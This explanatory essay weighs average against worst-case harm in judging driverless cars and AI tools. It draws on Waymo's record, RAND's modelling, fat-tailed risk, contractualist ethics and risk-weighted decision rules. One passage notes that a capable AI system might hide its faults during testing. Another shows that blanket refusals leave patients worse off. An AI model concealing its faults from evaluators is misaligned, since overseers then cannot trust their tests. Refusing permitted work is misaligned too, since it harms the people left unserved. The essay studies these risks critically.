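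Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, has argued for years that a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still be unacceptable if it drives negligently in some situations or shifts harm onto vulnerable people. In his 2024 analysis of the Cruise crash, he criticised the car for moving after the collision and the company for its reluctance to admit what had happened.

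Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists, which is evidence against the worry about vulnerable people in general. These figures are weak evidence about the risk to children near school buses, who are a tiny part of the total. If one of the bus violations had seriously injured a child, Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

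A harder objection to answer is that the critics hold Waymo to a rule that people break all the time. Counts by school bus drivers suggest that Americans illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year, and no Waymo is known to have hit a child while illegally passing a school bus. But Waymo can correct a fault in thousands of cars at once, while a ticket changes the behaviour of one driver at most. A fault could also affect more cars in future, since Claims Journal has reported plans to expand the fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars.

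The public's view is less clear. When AAA, an American motoring organisation, surveyed US drivers in early 2025, 61% said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 13% said they would trust one. This fits the earlier surveys, in which people demanded that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers. But the AAA question didn't mention crash rates, so we can't tell whether people were afraid despite knowing how Waymo compares with human drivers.

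Fear of driverless cars also doesn't closely follow their best-known failures. In AAA's surveys, the share of respondents who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, before the Cruise crash, and was 66% a few months after it. The 2025 survey came before the school-bus violations, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

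## Should a tool be judged by its average, its worst cases or both?

Two people can accept every figure in Waymo's record and still disagree about whether its cars should be on the road. One thinks mainly of the injuries the cars prevent, and the other of the stopped school buses they pass. They may disagree about how bad a severe failure is, and about whether it is fair to set one person's loss against another's gain.

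### The case for the average

If a hospital rejects Tool B because of its five severe errors and relies on its unaided pharmacists, the expected harm to patients is 3,400 units per 100,000 questions instead of 1,500. Usually nobody will ever identify the patients Tool B would have protected, and newspapers won't report the mistakes it would have prevented.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known version of this argument in 2017, using a model of US road deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their 500 scenarios:

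| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Self-driving cars reach 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives over time* reports that early release could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for cars that are 75% to 90% better than human drivers.

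Almost all of these lives are saved in the later years. Suppose 40,000 people a year would otherwise die on the roads. Cars that are 10% safer and drive a tenth of all miles would save 400 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles would save 28,800. Releasing slightly safer cars therefore saves lives mainly by getting much safer cars to do most of the driving sooner.

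Kalra and Groves give two reasons why it would. Cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, and drivers start switching earlier. In the two scenarios above, the second reason seems to matter more. If people switch at a steady pace, self-driving cars will have driven the equivalent of 24 years of all American traffic by 2070 if sales start in 2020, and 12 years if they start in 2040. This two-to-one ratio is close to the ratio of lives saved. The early cars' lower safety makes little difference because few people own them yet.

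The result therefore depends heavily on people buying cars that are only slightly safer than average. In the survey by Shariff and colleagues, only 11% said they would ride in a car 10% safer, although that figure is probably too low. Kalra and Groves explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) that their model doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. Users enter their own assumptions about both, and about traffic growth, improvements in ordinary cars and whether older self-driving cars can get upgrades. A result that holds in all 500 scenarios has been shown only for the combinations of assumptions the researchers chose to try.

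The argument also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone can't show this for deaths and injuries before release. A company could sincerely release a car that was 10% more dangerous. And a shocking crash could turn the public against the whole technology. Gustav Markkula of the University of Leeds told Professional Engineering that this could happen if the cars crashed in new ways, even if they crashed less often than people. Kalra accepted the risk of a backlash, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, which RAND disclosed, adding that neither had any influence on the work.)

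The early release that RAND modelled never happened. According to figures that IIHS collected, Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and about 39 million across three cities in 2024. At a steady pace, RAND's early scenario would have had self-driving cars covering about 8% of all American miles by 2024, or more than 200 billion. The gap suggests that building good enough cars was a bigger obstacle than any demand for perfection, though it doesn't refute the model, which wasn't a forecast. RAND's totals are therefore a poor estimate of the harm caution has caused so far, but its basic point that waiting also harms people is sound.

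### When the average is hard to know

Anyone who wants to minimise expected harm has to estimate it first. That is easy when no single case can change the average much, as with people's heights, but hard when the distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous cases make up most of the total, as with wealth or deaths in war.

Averages take more data to estimate when losses follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme losses are more common than in a normal, bell-shaped one. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated that if losses twice as large are eight times rarer, it takes 543 observations to get an average as stable as 30 observations give for a normal distribution. In the distribution behind the "80/20 rule", losses twice as large are only about 2.2 times rarer, and the same stability takes more than a billion extra observations. With fewer observations,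 the sample average will usually be too low, because most samples miss the largest losses. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average for casualties in past conflicts is three to four times the observed one.

Nobody has enough data to say whether harm from AI follows this pattern. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, reports that incidents per use seem to be falling while the largest possible loss per incident seems to be rising. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers do little to control the worst risks. Insurers then couldn't protect themselves by selling more policies, because one loss could dwarf everything else they had insured.

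Some evidence suggests that a model's error rate is a poor guide to how severe its errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 questions to 21 openly available language models and had other models grade each error from 0.5, a slight imprecision, to 4, an outright fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time. Among the more serious errors, those of Ministral-14B became about 13 times rarer with each extra point of severity, while those of DeepSeek-V3.2 became only 4.5 times rarer.

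On the AI graders' scores, 31 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. Wang gives more prominence to the 85 pairs found with human grading, but the human graders covered only 15 models, which make 105 pairs. The ranking of models also changed a lot when Wang used a coarser scale, and a scale that stops at 4 can't show whether harm in the world is fat-tailed. Still, for 17 of the 21 models, forecasts made from errors on easy questions were too low for the severe errors on hard questions, which should worry anyone who hopes to predict severe errors from mild ones.

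Defenders of the average can reply that many everyday tools can do only a limited amount of harm. A pharmacy tool's bad answer normally affects one patient, and in the example it never does more than 200 units of harm. When harm is limited, enough data will always give an accurate estimate of the average, but to estimate expected harm with a standard error of 10%, a developer needs about 4,900 graded answers from Tool A and about 890,000 from Tool B. Tool B's expected harm is only 25% lower, so a test of ordinary size could easily pick the wrong tool.

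The ceiling on harm also disappears when many copies of a tool fail together. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, mention a botched software update, a power cut that disables traffic lights and an overloaded mobile network, each of which could affect hundreds of driverless cars at once. A forecast that treats crashes as independent will miss such events. In principle, a calculation of expected harm should include them, but someone would have to guess their probability.

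### Harm that nobody can undo

A company can reverse a decision to hold back a tool, but not a death the tool causes. Navaie argues that this puts a heavier burden of proof on claims that advanced AI is safe, because the worst outcome could be an irreversible catastrophe. On this view, researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false, and should presume that any chance of catastrophe above zero is unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise.

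This reasoning is strongest for the risks Navaie has in mind. Humanity may not get to learn from a catastrophe, there is no record of past ones from which to calculate a rate, and a capable system might hide its faults during testing. A pharmacy tool's severe errors are just as irreversible for the patients, but the hospital can count them, compensate the families, and repair or withdraw the tool. Keeping the tool out also does irreversible harm to anyone who dies of a mistake it would have prevented. Pharmacists can make fatal errors too, so the mere possibility of one is not enough reason to ban Tool B.

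Navaie's principle that more severe harms require stronger evidence also applies to everyday tools. A museum could reasonably release an audio guide after a small test, and a hospital could reasonably demand hundreds of thousands of trials of a dosing tool. Navaie's four tiers of evidence fit everyday tools less well, because the tier depends on what a claim is used for. The top tier covers claims that justify deployment, so if people applied it to all software, a recipe app would need the same evidence as the dosing tool. Even alignment research, for which Navaie designed the tiers, seldom meets their standards. In a pilot check of ten papers, Navaie found none whose central claim had been independently verified.

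### Failures that people can plan around

Another reason to look beyond the average is that people can prepare for some failures. Drawing on safety engineering, Rabanser and colleagues prefer systems that fail predictably, even over systems that fail less often but without warning. Whether this is right depends on how often each system fails and how well people prepare.

Suppose a new tool gives dangerously wrong answers to every question about doses for newborns, which make up 200 of every 100,000 questions, and makes no other severe errors. That is 40 times as many severe errors as Tool B, whose five are scattered. If the pharmacists know about the flaw, they can answer those questions themselves, and the new tool becomes the safer one. But if they use the tool for more than five of the 200, or 2.5%, it does more severe harm than Tool B. Software that blocks questions about newborns might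 be that dependable, but a warning on the screen probably wouldn't be.

### Who bears the errors

Expected harm doesn't depend on who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers in the United States and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, however, every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would object, and with good reason.

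The example is powerful partly because it combines several complaints: more children die than before, the cars break the law, and engineers could presumably fix such a specific fault. Someone who cares only about total deaths would want that fault fixed too. Koopman and Widen quote a case that isolates the question of fairness better, in which a self-driving car kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but the added safety for occupants puts pedestrians in more danger. This would go against a 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles, which recommends that no category of road user face more risk, even if the total falls.

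A strict version of that rule would reject a tool if any group did worse, and with enough groups at least one will do worse by chance. Koopman's own version is more practical because it forbids only a substantive increase in risk to an identifiable group. Koopman and Widen also point out that companies can expose present road users to extra risk in order to improve the cars for future ones.

It also matters whether people chose the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which city officials have to move hazardous waste. In one variant, they can warn everyone, but some people will ignore the warnings and damage their lungs when they come to look. If the officials move the waste secretly instead, fewer people will be injured, but none of them will have had the chance to stay away. Minimising expected harm favours secrecy. Scanlon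 holds that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, which favours the warning. A pharmacist can choose whether to use Tool B, but the patient usually can't, so the pharmacist's consent doesn't settle whether the risk is fair.

### Judging a risk before or after it falls on someone

Under Scanlon's contractualism, an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one, however many there are. For example, it would be wrong to let one woman die to spare any number of people a mild headache. Choosing Tool B over Tool A looks similar, since it spares people 1,500 minor errors but adds five severe ones.

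But nobody knows in advance whom Tool B will hurt. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, presents a case from the philosopher Johann Frick that shows why this matters. A virus will kill a million children unless they all get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but each child will have one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
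- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely and does nothing for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors already know.

Someone who judges the outcome afterwards (ex post) will choose Vaccine 1, because under Vaccine 2 some children will almost certainly die, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick judges the choice beforehand (ex ante). If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to every child, so the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for their child. They couldn't say that to the 1,000 families under Vaccine 3, which Frick ranks last. Scanlon originally judged risks ex post but changed his position, crediting Frick.

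If Tool B's severe errors are scattered across the questions, the expected harm per question is 0.015 with Tool B and 0.02 with Tool A. Tool B is then the better choice on the ex ante view, but Tool A is better on the ex post view. If all five severe errors instead fall on the 200 questions about newborns, a newborn's expected harm with Tool B is about 5, which is 250 times as much as with Tool A. In that case, Tool B is the worse choice for newborns on both views.

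The ex ante verdict therefore depends on what people know, which Rüger considers a serious flaw. In one example, a villain will either shoot one of 26 hostages dead or disfigure the other 25, lowering each one's quality of life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone knows that Zeta is the one who would die, Frick's view rules out the killing. If nobody knows who would die, each hostage has an expected loss of 0.38 from the killing and 0.48 from the disfigurement, so Frick's view allows the killing. Rüger can't see why not knowing who would die should change the verdict.

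For AI, the flaw would give developers a reason not to find out whom their tools hurt. Frick can partly answer this, because his view excuses ignorance only when finding out would be a greater burden than people can reasonably expect anyone to bear. Sorting Tool B's errors by patient age would take very little effort, so a developer that hadn't done it couldn't claim the excuse.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a problem with each view: judging by actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, but judging only by expected outcomes (the ex ante view) makes contractualism hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If that is right, a hospital that chooses Tool B because it gives each patient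 the best expected outcome needs another principle to explain what it owes the five who are badly hurt.

### How cautious a rational person can be

People may also want to avoid the worst outcomes for their own sake. In standard decision theory, a rational person maximises expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Buchak's theory replaces the probability p of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one with a weight r(p), which might be p² for a cautious person.

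Suppose this person must choose between a certain harm of 10 and a coin toss that results in a harm of either 0 or 18. The toss has a lower expected harm, 9. But the person gives the 50% chance of no harm a weight of only 0.25, so the toss counts as a harm of 0.75 × 18, or 13.5, and the person chooses the certain harm. Buchak argues that this choice can be rational, because a person's goals alone don't determine how much a chance of doing well makes up for a chance of doing badly.

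The same cautious person would still choose Tool B for a single answer. Squaring p roughly doubles the weight of any small chance of harm, so Tool A's score rises from 0.02 to about 0.04 and Tool B's from 0.015 to about 0.03. The person would have to raise p to about the 35th power before preferring Tool A, and would then treat a 98% chance of a harmless answer as if it were slightly below 50%. Buchak's theory permits people to reject Tool B out of caution, but only if they are much more cautious than people ordinarily are.

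Defenders of expected utility reply that the extra weights are unnecessary. Someone who dreads severe errors can count each as 350 units of harm instead of 200, which makes Tool A the better choice. They also argue that the average should decide when a choice is repeated many times. A person who accepts the certain harm of 10 a thousand times suffers 10,000 units, while the coin tosses would almost surely have caused about 9,000. Extra weights can also make it rational to turn down free information, an implication Buchak accepts.

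The point about repetition applies well to a hospital that receives thousands of independent answers. It applies less well to a patient who depends on one answer, and it fails for a fault that every copy of a tool shares, because those harms occur together. Developers usually take risks for people whose attitudes to risk they don't know, and Buchak has also argued that anyone in that position should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

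### What worst-case standards cost

A pure worst-case standard ranks tools by their most harmful plausible failure. It can't separate most medical tools, because almost any tool that discusses drugs could plausibly give a fatal answer. Only a tool that never answers is certain to rank first. If Tool B refused every question, it would give no harmful answers, but the pharmacists would have to answer unaided and total harm would more than double.

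Refusals help only if the tool declines the questions it is likely to get badly wrong. Suppose Tool B declines 2,000 questions, including four of the five it would get dangerously wrong. Patients avoid 800 units of harm from those four errors, and the pharmacists' mistakes on the 2,000 questions add about 68. If Tool B instead declines 50,000 questions at random, patients avoid about 750 units of harm from the tool but suffer about 1,700 from the pharmacists' mistakes.

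Caution can also shift risk to other people. Koopman gives the example of robotaxis that stop in a traffic lane to reduce their own risk and then block emergency vehicles. Similarly, when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary hospital referral, it takes a bed and a doctor's time away from another patient.

A rule that requires a limit on the worst case bans any tool for which nobody can set one, such as a general-purpose system. Navaie therefore asks for safety claims that outsiders can reconstruct and challenge, though these claims don't certify that the system is safe. This is a sensible way to improve the evidence, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

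### Rules that combine the two

The most promising rules limit severe failures without ignoring everything else. The table applies several rules to the two tools, on the assumption that their error rates are known exactly:

| Rule | Choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm | B | Counting a severe error as more than 300 units |
| Least harmful worst case | A | A plausible way for Tool A to do 200 units of harm |
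| Lowest expected harm, with at most 1 severe error per 100,000 answers | A | Raising the cap to 5, or preventing four of Tool B's severe errors |
| Lowest CVaR over the worst 0.1% of uses | A | Averaging over more than the worst 1.5% |
| No worse than unaided pharmacists on minor or severe errors | A | Cutting Tool B's severe errors from five to two |
| At most 1 severe error per 100,000 after review that catches 80% of them | B | Reviewers who catch fewer than 80% |

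If a cap on severe errors rules out Tool B, choosing Tool A means accepting 1,500 extra minor errors to avoid five severe ones. That is worthwhile only if one severe error is at least as bad as 300 minor ones. If it is only as bad as 200, the cap leaves patients slightly worse off overall. The advantage of a cap is that people don't have to agree on this ratio, and a company can't quietly lower it until its tool passes. But a cap on severe errors alone would still select Tool A if it made 20,000 minor errors.

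Koopman proposes setting several minimum standards at once, so that excellent results on one can't make up for failing another. If the unaided pharmacists are the standard for each kind of error, Tool A passes on both and Tool B fails on severe errors. This is a fair rule for replacing people, since a tool that passes doesn't make either kind of error more common. But each standard still involves a judgment about how much safety is worth, and with enough standards no tool will pass.

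With a cap on severe errors, one more error can turn a pass into a fail. Minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this, and CVaR can also separate tools much more clearly than an average does. When Abhishek and colleagues compared language models on the worst 5% of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.69 and Mistral-Large 5.99, where lower is better. But CVaR doesn't reflect improvements to ordinary answers. A weighted mix of CVaR and the average does, if people can agree on the weights. If CVaR covers the worst 0.1% of uses, Tool A scores better overall once CVaR gets more than about 1/2,000 of the weight.

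The last rule in the table depends on how much people check. If the hospital will accept one severe error per 100,000 answers reaching patients, it can work out how often the tool itself may fail:

permitted failure rate = 1 in 100,000 ÷ (1 − share of severe errors that reviewers catch)

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the permitted rate is 1 in 20,000, which Tool B just meets. If they catch half, it is 1 in 50,000, and Tool B fails. Without review, Tool B's error rate would have to be five times lower. This rule suits a tool that starts as an assistant and gradually takes over the work, but the hospital has to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. In the Ohio State experiment, nursing students and nurses mostly followed the AI even when the patient's data contradicted it, so 80% could be far too optimistic.

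The choice also changes if Tool B's developer can repair it. If a block on overdoses prevented four of the five severe errors, Tool B's expected harm would fall to 700, and it would be the better choice under both the cap and the comparison with pharmacists. Tool A would still have the lower CVaR over the worst 0.1% of uses, at 1 compared with about 3 for Tool B.

In practice the hospital would have to estimate error rates from test results. By the rule of three, Tool A would need about 300,000 test answers without a severe error to show that it met the cap. Until then, a hospital that applied the cap strictly couldn't approve either tool, and its pharmacists would keep making about two severe errors in every 100,000 answers.
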